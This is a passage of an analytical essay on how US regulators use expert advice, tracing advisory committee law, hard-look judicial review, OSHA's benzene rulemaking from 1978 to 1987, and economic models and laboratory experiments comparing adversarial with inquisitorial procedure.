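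### Advisory committees under the 1972 Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers groups that an agency sets up or uses for advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Before a committee can meet, the agency must file a charter stating its purpose. The charter expires after two years unless the agency renews it or Congress has provided otherwise. Congress added the expiry date to get rid of committees that had outlived their use, but it also gives each new administration an easy way to close a committee it dislikes.

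The agency must announce meetings in advance and hold them in public unless an exemption applies, such as the one for trade secrets. Anyone may submit a written statement and read the minutes and the papers the committee used. The agency must keep the membership "fairly balanced" in points of view and in the functions the committee performs. It must also prevent special interests and the officials who appoint the members from improperly influencing the advice.

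The FDA and EPA use advisory committees differently. In the FDA's reviews of drugs and food additives, as Jasanoff describes them, outside experts evaluate the evidence early and sometimes advise on what the agency should do. FDA committees also vote, so researchers have been able to compare members' votes with their financial ties. At EPA, staff usually write the assessment first and then defend it before a committee that acts more like a panel of judges, as they did in the disputes over ozone and the apple chemical Alar.

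The Act leaves the agency a lot of control. The agency picks the members and writes the questions. One of its officials approves each agenda, attends every meeting and may adjourn it. Subcommittees can usually work in private if they report to the full committee. The Act does not specify which points of view have to balance. Judges have given agencies wide latitude on this, and some doubt that the balance requirement gives them a standard to enforce. A panel with toxicologists from industry, a university and a state government may be balanced by employer even if all three agree on the main question before the panel.

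In October 2017 EPA's head, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from its advisory committees, saying the grants compromised their independence. The order removed many university researchers but did not affect scientists paid by companies. A federal appeals court ruled against it in 2020 because EPA had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier view that such grants created no conflict. The court did not decide who should sit on the committees. An agency that gave better reasons, or quietly appointed different people as terms ended, would have been much harder to challenge.

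Agencies can also reduce their own duty to ask for advice. In July 2025 OSHA revoked a regulation that had required its head to consult the construction safety committee on every construction standard, as AIHA's *"Aggressive Deregulatory Efforts" Include One Final Rule, Many Proposed Rules by OSHA* (2025) reports. OSHA staff still discussed proposed rules with the committee twice in spring 2026. The most direct method is to dismiss the members, as the health department did with its vaccine advisers in 2025.

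### Hard-look review

Judges may annul a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". In the 1970s appeals judges began to apply this standard more strictly than its wording suggests, asking whether an agency had taken a "hard look" at the problem. The Supreme Court endorsed a version of this review in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983).

In 1977 the transport department ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically, and it expected the rule to save about 12,000 lives a year. Carmakers chose detachable automatic belts for nearly all their models. In 1981, under a new president, the department's safety agency cancelled the rule, arguing that it could no longer be sure of the benefits because many people would detach the belts.

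All nine justices found this reasoning inadequate because the agency had not discussed requiring airbags, which it could have done if detachable belts did not work. Five justices also faulted the agency for not considering a difference between automatic and ordinary belts. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so laziness would increase its use.

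The Court said a rule fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to count as a difference of expert opinion. Judges may not uphold a rule for reasons the agency did not give. An agency that loses can therefore adopt the same rule again with a better explanation. The transport department instead issued a new version of the requirement in 1984.

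Hard-look review resembles the *Pfizer* test, under which EU ministers who reject expert advice must give reasons of equal scientific standing. But hard-look review applies to every important step in an agency's reasoning, whether or not a committee has given advice. It applies equally to making and repealing rules.

In a nuclear waste case decided less than three weeks before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its own field at the frontiers of science. The two rulings are compatible because *State Farm* concerns gaps in an agency's reasoning, while the nuclear waste case concerns choices between reasonable scientific views. In practice, a judge who dislikes a rule can often describe a scientific choice as a gap in reasoning.

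### What Loper Bright changed

Some lawsuits depend on the meaning of the statute and very little on the evidence. From 1984, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether herring boats had to pay for observers the government could put on board. Judges must now decide the best reading themselves, though they may give weight to the agency's view, especially if it is long-standing or draws on expertise.

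The ruling did not change how much courts defer to agencies on facts and policy choices. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set "appropriate" limits. Judges then check only that the agency stays within the authority Congress gave it and reasons properly. Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain in force.

Legal and scientific questions can be hard to separate. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the statute on biological drugs. This question is about the meaning of a word in a law, but a biochemist could answer it better than most judges.

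The following year, the Supreme Court was fairly favourable to agencies on plainly technical questions. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), it unanimously threw out an appeals court ruling that the FDA had acted arbitrarily when it refused to authorise flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about the environmental review of a railway in Utah, it told judges to defer substantially to the agency on how far such a review must go. These are only two cases, and the FDA won only after taking its case to the Supreme Court. Agencies are now at greater risk when a scientific programme depends on a contestable reading of an old statute. OSHA faced this problem with benzene in 1980, before *Chevron*.

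### Benzene, 1978 to 1987

Benzene is a solvent, a raw material for plastics and a component of petrol. In 1971 OSHA adopted a private standards body's 1969 limit of 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours. The limit was enough to prevent the blood disorders that most worried experts at the time. The history of what followed comes mainly from Justice John Paul Stevens's leading opinion in the Supreme Court case, *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980).

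The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), OSHA's research arm, reported in 1974 that benzene might cause leukaemia. It recommended no change to the exposure limit, because all the known cases had involved very high exposures. In 1976 it called the link conclusive and recommended a limit of 1 ppm, although it still had no data on how the risk varied with dose. In April 1977 it sent OSHA early results from two factories in Ohio, where workers exposed in the 1940s had at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia. OSHA issued an emergency limit of 1 ppm, but an appeals court blocked it two days before it was due to take effect. OSHA held hearings that July and issued a permanent rule on 10 February 1978.

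OSHA presumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and it read its statute as requiring the lowest feasible limit in such cases. It therefore asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. OSHA estimated that the rule would cost $266 million in equipment and up to $205 million more in the first year, and would reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

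The evidence about low doses was thin. NIOSH's report had wrongly suggested that exposures in the Ohio factories were mostly between zero and 15 ppm, and during the rulemaking OSHA had to concede that the study did not show leukaemia below 25 ppm. The remaining evidence was a Dow Chemical study that found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected. The study did not present these deaths as proof, because all three workers had probably handled other suspect chemicals.

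An industry witness estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is at most 15 deaths, or 0.5 per 1,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate but did not produce its own, saying that precise figures were impossible.

On 2 July 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that a "safe" workplace did not have to be free of all risk. Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at 10 ppm more likely than not posed a "significant" risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA did not need scientific certainty and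 could use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. Stevens stressed that the Court had rejected none of OSHA's factual findings. The agency lost because it had misread its statute and so had never made the required finding. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, accused the plurality of bending the statute to fit its own views of good policy.

A year later the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust and ruled that the agency did not have to weigh costs against benefits. OSHA still had to estimate the risk of benzene.

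NIOSH improved its study of the Ohio workers by estimating each one's cumulative exposure, and its director, James Millar, presented the results to OSHA in August 1985 (Millar's *NIOSH testimony to DOL on benzene and leukemia*). A representative of the Chemical Manufacturers Association questioned NIOSH about its reading of a table in a separate study of chemical workers, and the institute replied in writing. The Ohio study, published in a medical journal as *Benzene and leukemia* (1987), measured exposure in ppm-years, so ten years at 4 ppm count as 40. The leukaemia death rate was about normal below 40 ppm-years, three times the expected rate from 40 to 199, 12 times in the next band and 66 times in the highest. Over 45 years, a worker would accumulate 450 ppm-years at the old limit, which falls in the highest band, and 45 ppm-years at 1 ppm. The figures for single bands are rough because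 the cohort was small, and even the overall rate, 3.4 times the expected one, had a margin of error from 1.5 to 6.4. But the rates rose steeply with dose, and evidence of that kind had been missing in 1978.

OSHA's new rule, *Benzene* (1987), set the limit at 1 ppm from 10 December 1987, with a short-term limit of 5 ppm. NIOSH had argued that an average of 1 ppm would protect too little without a short-term limit, and had also asked for a much stricter average of 0.1 ppm. According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), OSHA's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm, and the agency did not set a lower limit only because of feasibility. If risk rises in proportion to dose, the old limit of 10 ppm implied about 100 deaths per 1,000. The industry's estimate of 0.5 per 1,000 is not directly comparable, because it described actual exposures, most of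 them far below 10 ppm. Even so, OSHA's estimate made a much stronger case for its rule, although the agency had earlier called a numerical estimate impossible.

### What the delay cost

The dispute produced an estimate of risk but did not change the eight-hour limit that OSHA had set in 1978. Workers waited nine years and ten months for that limit. The judges made the delay possible but did not cause all of it. The lawsuit took less than two and a half years, and the rest of the time went to new research, a new proposal and hearings, mostly under an administration that had promised less regulation.

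Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, estimated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. The range is wide because the three studies they used gave different estimates of the risk. About 370 workers were exposed to more than 10 ppm, which the old limit already prohibited, so better enforcement would have helped them more than a new rule. But about 9,600 others were exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm. Their main point, that waiting for better evidence also causes deaths, does not depend on the exact number.

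The ruling had a larger effect on other chemicals. Since 1980 OSHA has generally estimated the risk from a lifetime's exposure before setting a limit, and has treated one death per 1,000 workers over 45 years as a clearly significant risk. In 1989 it tried to catch up by lowering 212 limits and adding 164 new ones in a single rule, which it expected to prevent 683 deaths a year. Industry groups called the evidence too general, and unions called several limits too weak. Together they challenged 23 of the rule's 428 limits. In 1992 an appeals court annulled all 428 because OSHA had not shown how large the risk from each substance was, or that compliance was feasible in each industry. In its 2014 review, OSHA wrote that most of its limits had not changed since 1971.

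*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that OSHA standards between 1981 and 2010 took 15 months to 19 years to set, and more than seven years on average. Officials and experts blamed extra procedural steps, shifting priorities and strict judicial review. OSHA has to support its rules with "substantial evidence", which many lawyers consider a stricter test than the one most agencies face. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA takes about 50 per cent longer than EPA to set a standard, although EPA's rules are also constantly challenged in court, so contested procedure alone cannot explain OSHA's pace. The nine standards with deadlines set by Congress, out of the 58 that GAO examined, took about half as long on average. Congress may have set deadlines for easier or more urgent cases, but the difference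 suggests that an agency can move faster without giving up public comment or court review.

The significant-risk test can also justify doing nothing. According to a Department of Justice brief, OSHA declined to lower dust limits for cottonseed mills in 1985 because it saw too little evidence of significant risk. All the medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological effect and recommended medical surveillance of the workers, partly to gather the missing evidence.

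The EU has since adopted a stricter benzene limit than the United States. In 2018 the risk assessment committee of the EU's chemicals agency advised a limit of 0.05 ppm, according to *Accurate low-dose exposure assessment of benzene and monoaromatic compounds by diffusive sampling*. After an impact assessment and advice from a committee of governments, employers and unions, a 2022 directive set the limit at 0.2 ppm, which has applied since April 2026. The American limit is still 1 ppm. OSHA adopted it 17 years before the EU set the same limit in its 2004 directive, so which system looks faster depends on the period compared.

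### Who can afford to take part

Some data support the complaint that open contest favours those who can pay for scientists and lawyers. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. Industry sent about four-fifths of the comments, and public-interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. The number of comments does not measure influence, but where only one side sends technical criticism, an agency that answers every point will mostly be responding to that side.

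Delay adds to this advantage. A company that spends $1 million a year on a lawsuit to postpone $10 million a year in compliance costs saves money even if it loses. Workers who would benefit from the rule have no similar way to gain from delay. *Why OSHA Can't Regulate*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, blames three decades of attacks by business and its allies in Congress for weakening OSHA's will to make rules. GAO's list of causes includes more ordinary problems, such as staff moving to other priorities, so those attacks are probably only part of the explanation.

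Constant attack also affects how an agency presents its science. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, observes that EPA often had to appear as one party in a dispute before a court or its own advisory committee, which made it hard to look neutral. Over time it defended its findings less by arguing that they were true and more by pointing to the procedures it had followed. A long procedural record may satisfy a judge without improving the underlying estimate.

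Defenders of open contest can point to the same benzene case. OSHA had based its emergency limit partly on incorrect exposure figures, and it corrected them before the final rule. A closed committee might also have caught the mistake, but outsiders could not have checked. Outsiders can also look for hidden influence, because comments, studies and testimony go into a public file. In its 2014 review, OSHA asked anyone submitting research to name the funders and to say whether an interested party had reviewed the work beforehand. OSHA could not require these disclosures, but a rival who knew of an undisclosed sponsor could add that information to the file.

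Adversarial procedure does not always weaken protection. In the pesticide lawsuits of the 1970s, judges accepted EPA's view that no safe threshold for carcinogens could be assumed in practice, and that tests on mice were good enough evidence to act on. Jasanoff concludes that the litigation on the whole strengthened EPA's credibility. Slow procedure also protects existing rules, because an agency that wants to weaken one must publish a proposal, answer comments and withstand hard-look review in court. In July 2025 OSHA proposed to revise the respirator requirements in its benzene standard. AIHA (2026) reported that more than a year later, OSHA had published no further notice on the proposal.

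## Formal models: advocates or a neutral investigator

OSHA corrected its exposure figures for benzene during a public contest, but we can't know whether a closed committee would have found the mistake too. Economists have used models to study the question more generally. In a typical model, a decision-maker has to settle one issue, such as how much one party owes another. She can investigate it herself or hear two parties who want opposite answers. The economist compares how accurate the decisions are under each method and how much the evidence costs.

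Economists use "inquisitorial" in two ways. Usually they mean that a neutral investigator looks for the evidence. But Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, point out that in civil cases the parties supply most of the evidence even in countries with inquisitorial courts. The judge there is inquisitorial because she controls whom to hear and what to ask. EFSA's panels resemble this second kind of inquisitor, since companies commission most of the studies the panels read.

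### What silence can reveal

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin 1998) provides the strongest result in favour of contest. It finds that hearing opposing parties is strictly better than having the arbitrator investigate alone, even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof. An arbitrator who hears two parties can decide which of them loses if neither proves its case, and so can learn something even from a hearing that seems inconclusive. Models of this type assume that the parties can hide evidence but cannot forge it.

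An invented example, much simpler than Shin's model, shows how this works. A regulator must decide whether a substance is harmful, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The manufacturer would find proof of the truth 80 per cent of the time, a campaign group 40 per cent and the regulator 60 per cent. If she investigates alone, she has to guess in the remaining 40 per cent of cases and guesses correctly in half of them, so she is right 80 per cent of the time.

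Now suppose she hears both sides and announces that she will treat the substance as harmful unless someone proves otherwise. If it is harmful, she is always right, because nobody can prove that it is safe. If it is harmless, the manufacturer proves it 80 per cent of the time. Overall she is right 90 per cent of the time, although the two parties are on average no better informed than she was.

If she puts the burden on the campaign group instead, she is right only 70 per cent of the time, which is worse than investigating alone. If both parties would find proof 60 per cent of the time, she is right 80 per cent of the time whether she uses a contest or investigates alone. So in this example the gain comes entirely from making the better-informed side prove its case.

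European law already does this for pesticides and food additives, where the company has to show that its product is safe. American law on workplace chemicals does roughly the opposite. After the *Benzene* ruling, OSHA had to show a significant risk, although employers usually know more than the agency about what their workers breathe. The European arrangement looks better on accuracy alone, though other considerations, such as fairness to someone accused of wrongdoing, also matter in deciding who bears the burden of proof.

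The example depends on conclusive proof, which regulators rarely have. A company that submits only its favourable studies can make a strong impression without proving anything.

### Why one investigator may look at only one side

Shin assumes that the parties already have information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask how a decision-maker can get anyone to look for it. Searching takes effort, which she cannot observe. She can keep the status quo or move in one of two directions, and there may be evidence for either direction. She keeps the status quo if the investigator finds no evidence, or finds evidence for both directions, which cancels out. She can make an investigator's reward depend on the decision, but not on the effort or the evidence itself.

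Suppose a regulator can tighten a limit, relax it or keep it. One search looks for evidence of harm, another looks for evidence that the limit is needlessly strict, and each succeeds half the time. The regulator hires one investigator and promises him a bonus if the limit changes. If he does only one search, he has a 50 per cent chance of the bonus. If he does both, the limit changes only when exactly one succeeds, which also has a 50 per cent chance. The second search adds work without improving his chance of the bonus, so no bonus is large enough to make him do it. A bonus for keeping the limit would be worse, since he could earn it by not searching at all.

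Hiring two advocates solves the problem. One gets a bonus if the regulator tightens the limit, and the other gets a bonus if she relaxes it. When both search, each earns the bonus 25 per cent of the time, and an advocate who does not search never earns it. A bonus of slightly more than four times the cost of a search is therefore enough to keep both searching.

A large enough bonus can sometimes persuade the single investigator to do both searches. It can if each search succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, but his average pay has to be six times the cost of one search. Two advocates would do the same work for twice the cost of one search, which only covers their effort.

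Much of this depends on the assumption that agents' rewards depend on the decision made. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the Bulletin of Economic Research, allows contracts that pay for the information an agent provides. In its model, partisan agents still cost less than impartial ones, especially when they work as opposing advocates.

EFSA panel members' pay does not depend on whether the Commission approves a pesticide, and some scientists will look for contrary evidence because they are curious or would be embarrassed to miss it. But a member who finds a long dossier convincing gets little reward for looking for another week for reasons to doubt it. A committee could use the economists' idea without adopting American procedure, for instance by asking two of its members to make the best case against a draft opinion.

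### The highest figure and the lowest

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat the two procedures as two ways of estimating a number. In their model, a neutral investigator averages a sample. The opposed parties know more than the investigator, but each produces only the evidence that favours it most, so the court has to base its estimate on the two extremes. Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither procedure dominates the other.

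This example is in the spirit of their paper but uses invented numbers. Each piece of evidence is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so the true mean is 0.5. An investigator who averages ten draws gets an estimate with a variance of 1/120. If one party reports the highest of the ten draws and the other reports the lowest, the midpoint between them has a variance of 1/264. The investigator would need to average 22 draws to match that. The midpoint is more precise because values cannot go above 1 or below 0, and the extremes of ten draws usually lie close to those limits.

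Now suppose the party who wants a high number has ten draws and the other has two. The highest of ten draws is on average 10/11, or 0.91, and the lowest of two is on average 1/3. The expected midpoint is about 0.62, well above the truth, although neither party has said anything false. If the richer party puts in more effort and takes 100 draws, the expected midpoint moves slightly further from the truth, to 0.66.

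| Method | Expected estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 10 draws | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Midpoint of the highest and lowest of 10 draws | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Midpoint, with 10 draws on one side and 2 on the other | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| The same midpoint, corrected for the known bias | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Average of 3 draws | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Measured by typical error (the square root of the average squared error), a contest between unequal sides that uses twelve draws is about as accurate as a neutral investigator's average of three. A decision-maker can subtract the bias only if she knows how many draws each side had, which is one argument for a register of studies like EFSA's. Even then, her estimate is less accurate than an average of ten draws.

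Contest can therefore give very precise estimates when the sides are well matched, but badly biased ones when they are not. Even in the matched case, the example overstates the precision of contest because it uses a distribution in which extremes are unusually informative. Klaassen (1995), in *Finite Sample Optimality of Extremes and Mid-Range*, shows that the midpoint between the two extremes is the best estimator of its kind for the centre of a uniform distribution, at every sample size. With ten draws from a bell curve, however, the midpoint has nearly twice the variance of the average. Toxicology and epidemiology produce occasional freak results, and a procedure that relies on the two most extreme studies gives these results the most weight.

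An earlier paper, Froeb and Kobayashi's *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (1996), is more favorable to competition between advocates. It models a jury that starts out prejudiced and mistakes the parties' selected evidence for a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, provided both sides choose to produce evidence. In regulation that condition often fails, because one side may have no money for studies or no access to the facts. Advanced AI is an extreme case, since developers hold most of the information about their own models.

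Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, reach a similar conclusion about money. They find that the adversarial procedure always has the lower social cost for any given level of justice, but that the inquisitorial one may still be better because the state controls all the spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, the parties' spending depends mainly on their wealth, which can lead to too little investigation and large inequalities. They wrote about criminal trials, but a union facing a chemical manufacturer has much the same problem as a poor defendant.

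### When the parties can exaggerate

In the models discussed so far, the parties can hide evidence but not distort it. Emons and Fluet allow distortion and also count what the parties spend on testimony. One of their examples is a regulatory hearing over the rent that an established telephone company may charge a rival for its local lines. Both companies know the right rent, but the arbiter knows it only roughly.

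They begin with a version in which nobody can lie. Suppose the arbiter expects the right rent to be 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and testifying costs 5. The established company testifies only if the right rent is at least 55, because below that it would gain less than 5. The rival testifies only if the right rent is 45 or below. In between, neither testifies, and the arbiter sets the rent at 50, which is wrong by less than 5. The companies never both testify, because the second would be paying to repeat what the arbiter already knew.

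An inquisitorial arbiter decides in advance whether to order testimony. If she orders it, she always gets the right answer and someone pays 5. If she doesn't, she always sets 50. She can't order testimony only in the cases that warrant it, because the companies know which cases those are and she doesn't.

Which procedure is better depends on how much mistakes matter. Emons and Fluet assume that the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size. With the numbers above, contest is better if a mistake of 10 does society between about 3 and 62 units of harm. Below that range, the arbiter does better to hear nobody, and above it, she does better to order testimony every time.

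In the main version of the model, a party can exaggerate, but the cost rises faster the further the claim is from the truth. Emons and Fluet (2009), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of expert witnesses who charge more the more they distort. A slight exaggeration costs almost nothing and still moves the decision, so nearly every party that testifies exaggerates. The arbiter expects this and discounts the claim by the right amount to arrive at the true figure, so the money spent on exaggeration is wasted.

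An arbiter can reduce the waste by ordering both parties to testify. She averages their claims, so each claim has half as much influence and each party has less reason to exaggerate. Under the cost formula in the 2009 version, a party ordered to testify alone exaggerates by one unit, at a cost of half a unit. Two parties testifying together exaggerate by half a unit each, at a combined cost of a quarter of a unit. So when exaggerating costs a lot and appearing costs little, the best procedure is one in which the arbiter decides who appears and hears both sides, however much weight she gives to accuracy.

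The weak point is the assumption that the arbiter knows exactly how much each party gains and loses by exaggerating, and corrects for it perfectly. Laboratory experiments can show how well real people do this. It is also hard to imagine that both parties know a chemical's effects at low doses when even scientists who have studied it for years do not.

### When everyone has the same evidence

In many regulatory disputes, both sides have read the same studies but disagree about what they mean. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) examine this situation in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, where each party offers an interpretation of the shared evidence and a court chooses the one that seems to explain it better.

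If the court can always tell which is better, both parties offer the same interpretation, the most likely one. Any party that exaggerated would lose to an opponent who exaggerated a little less. If the court sometimes makes mistakes, exaggeration begins to pay, because a less plausible interpretation may win and is worth more when it does. The plaintiff's chance of winning is

L_P^λ / (L_P^λ + L_D^λ)

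where L_P and L_D are the likelihoods of the plaintiff's and the defendant's interpretations given the evidence, and λ measures how well the court can tell them apart. Suppose that the plaintiff's interpretation is four times as likely as the defendant's. If λ is 0, the court is tossing a coin and the plaintiff wins half the time. If λ is 1, the plaintiff wins 80 per cent of the time, and if λ is 2, 94 per cent.

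The mistakes don't necessarily average out. Depending on the evidence, one side may gain more than the other from exaggerating, and decisions then lean towards the side with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. The bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing interpretations or as evidence accumulates.

This is a more serious objection to adversarial oversight of science than the cost of lawyers. The low-dose extrapolations of the 1970s involved little evidence, several defensible interpretations and judges without scientific training, all of which make the bias worse. One remedy is a neutral expert who interprets the evidence for the court. Froeb and colleagues describe this as probably the most commonly requested reform of adversarial justice in the United States. A scientific committee that reviews an agency's analysis before lawsuits start does something similar.

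### How well the models fit regulation

Each of these models has a neutral decision-maker who wants to get the answer right, which is a doubtful description of a regulator. An American agency judges the objections to its own proposal, and the court that reviews the rule doesn't fit the models either, because it does not pick a number between two claims. The models are also of little use for understanding capture, because a captured investigator would not want an accurate answer. If capture is common, letting opponents contest decisions is more valuable than these comparisons suggest, because they can expose a bad decision without relying on the decision-maker's good faith.

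Regulatory disputes also have more than two sides. On benzene, NIOSH wanted a stricter average limit than OSHA did, while industry wanted a looser one. The two-sided model is a fair approximation when the dispute is over a single number, because everyone wants it either higher or lower. But companies on the same side may each wait for another to pay for a study. Worse, both parties at a hearing may want to hide the same fact. For example, an employer and a union that want a factory to stay open may both keep quiet about what it releases into the river. A third party with different interests would help, if it knew there was something to look for.

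The public's interest in a rule is often large in total but small for each person. Suppose a rule is worth $5 each to 10 million people, or $50 million in total, and costs ten companies $4 million each, or $40 million. The rule is worth having, but any of the companies would gladly pay a toxicologist $100,000 to attack it, while nobody would pay even $100 to defend a $5 benefit. Campaign groups provide some of the missing defence. *Public Interest Advocacy*, an encyclopedia entry, puts them at under 5 per cent of the interest groups in Washington, though they get a disproportionately large share of press attention and places at congressional hearings. Good Authority's *Civic engagement is a cause of special interests, not a solution* gives a more optimistic account. It counts more than 1,600 Washington organisations that claim to speak for public interests and ideas, and attributes their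 success to their reputations and knowledge of policy rather than to campaign money.

Neither figure shows how many of these groups can afford to commission a study or check someone else's. It is more informative that public-interest groups commented on fewer than half of EPA's rules on toxic air pollutants, which suggests that the unequal contest in the numerical example is common. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, this problem doesn't arise because the decision-maker hires and pays both advocates. Their result therefore supports publicly funding the weaker side more than it supports relying on whichever groups choose to take part. NIOSH acted somewhat like a publicly funded advocate for the weaker side in the dispute over benzene.

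Experts also have reputations, which most of these models leave out. A toxicologist who will appear before the same committee for twenty years has more to lose from a misleading report than a party to a single lawsuit, so exaggeration and one-sided searching are less attractive to her. But she may protect her reputation with industry if she hopes for work there, or hesitate to contradict what most of her colleagues believe if she wants their respect. Decision-makers may have careers to consider as well. Froeb and colleagues cite research on arbitrators who compromise to stay acceptable to both sides and be hired again, and a committee member who hopes for another term could have similar reasons to compromise.

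The models fit worst where people disagree about values. They all assume that there is a right answer and that mistakes are bad because they miss it. Emons and Fluet, for instance, treat an overestimate as exactly as harmful as an underestimate of the same size. In regulation, the parties are often arguing about how bad each mistake would be. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 30 per cent chance that a pesticide is dangerous. Someone who thinks leaving a dangerous product on sale is nine times as bad as banning a safe one will want a ban if the chance of danger is above 10 per cent, while someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad will want one only if it is above 50 per cent. They have no factual dispute for a hearing or a committee to settle, and better evidence would bring them to agree only if it moved the estimate below 10 per cent or above 50.

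## Laboratory experiments on adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

The formal models assume that advocates' effort matches their incentives and that a decision-maker knows how far to discount what they tell her. Psychologists had begun to study how advocates and decision-makers behave long before economists wrote the models. In the early 1970s John Thibaut, a psychologist, Laurens Walker, a law professor, and their student Allan Lind ran a series of experiments at the University of North Carolina to test whether the American trial deserved its reputation for finding the facts.

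### How advocates search and what they pass on

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had 104 first-year law students play lawyers in a criminal case. A man had been knocked down in a tavern and had stabbed the man who did it with a piece of glass, and the issue was whether this was lawful self-defence. The students bought facts about the case with points that they believed would count towards their pay, and each fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to send to the judge. Half of the students were advocates, who earned more if their client won. The rest had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The experimenters also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student found favoured the student's side.

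Advocates bought more facts than neutral lawyers only when most of the facts were unfavourable to their side. With 25 per cent of the facts in their favour, advocates bought 26 on average, while neutral lawyers bought about 20. With balanced or favourable facts, the two groups did not differ significantly in the statistical sense. In a lopsided case, the published averages add up to 44.5 facts for two opposed advocates and 42.5 for two neutral lawyers. The totals are close because the advocate with the stronger case stopped early. The judge received about the same number of different facts, 18 to 20, under every arrangement.

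The neutral lawyers' effort is surprising because they lost points for every fact they bought and could gain nothing from it. Purely selfish students would have bought none. Dewatripont and Tirole's model, in which nobody searches without a reward tied to the decision, therefore underestimates how much people will search when they have simply been told to be fair. But the experiment was a single short task, and panel members may be less diligent by their hundredth dossier.

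The two groups differed much more in what they passed on. Neutral lawyers sent the judge nearly the same mix of facts they had found, while advocates left out almost everything that hurt their client. The table shows the combined effect when the judge heard from both lawyers.

| Share of discovered facts favouring party A | Share the judge heard from two neutral lawyers | From two opposed advocates | From an advocate for A and a neutral lawyer |
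|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 36% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 64% | 88% |

Two advocates made a lopsided case look closer than it was. Lind and colleagues saw some merit in this, because the first facts found may be unrepresentative, and the losing side's extra search then corrects for that. They also recognised the drawback. If three-quarters of the evidence points to harm, a regulator who hears two advocates will think the matter more doubtful than it is.

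The last column may be the most relevant to regulation, where a company with paid advocates often faces an official or panel that is trying to be fair. Evenly divided evidence reached the judge as 60 to 40 in favour of the side with the advocate, even though the neutral lawyer had done nothing wrong. A conscientious panel does not correct for a one-sided submission unless it looks for what the submission left out.

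In their review of Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book of collected experiments, Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real lawyers would search harder in a weak case. Each student had only one case, whereas a busy lawyer might drop a weak case and work on another. A campaign group that must choose among dozens of proposed rules could well do the same.

Partisanship can also change the evidence. In two experiments, with 52 and 51 witnesses, researchers showed each witness a film of a fight, had either a partisan or a neutral lawyer interview them, and held a trial a week later. Witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer tended to slant their testimony towards that lawyer's client, and the slant influenced people who had not seen the film. The effect depended on the lawyer's personality, and the less manipulative partisan lawyers often got testimony that hurt their own side.

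### Prejudiced judges

In a 1972 experiment by Thibaut, Walker and Lind, college students acting as judges heard 50 short statements about a tavern fight, half suggesting that the violence was lawful self-defence and half that it was not. The experimenters had prejudiced some of the students beforehand by reading them a series of cases in which such conduct mostly turned out to be unlawful. Some students in each group heard all 50 statements from one person, while the others heard 25 from a prosecutor and 25 from a defender. The number of presenters made no significant difference to the unprejudiced students' verdicts, but the prejudiced students convicted significantly more often when they heard everything from one person.

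The result fits Froeb and Kobayashi's argument that competing advocates can correct a biased decision-maker. Diamond and Zeisel's explanation is that listeners discount what an obvious partisan says but are less skeptical of a speaker who seems neutral. This should worry designers of expert committees, because an official who already expects a product to be safe may notice mainly the reassuring parts of a balanced report.

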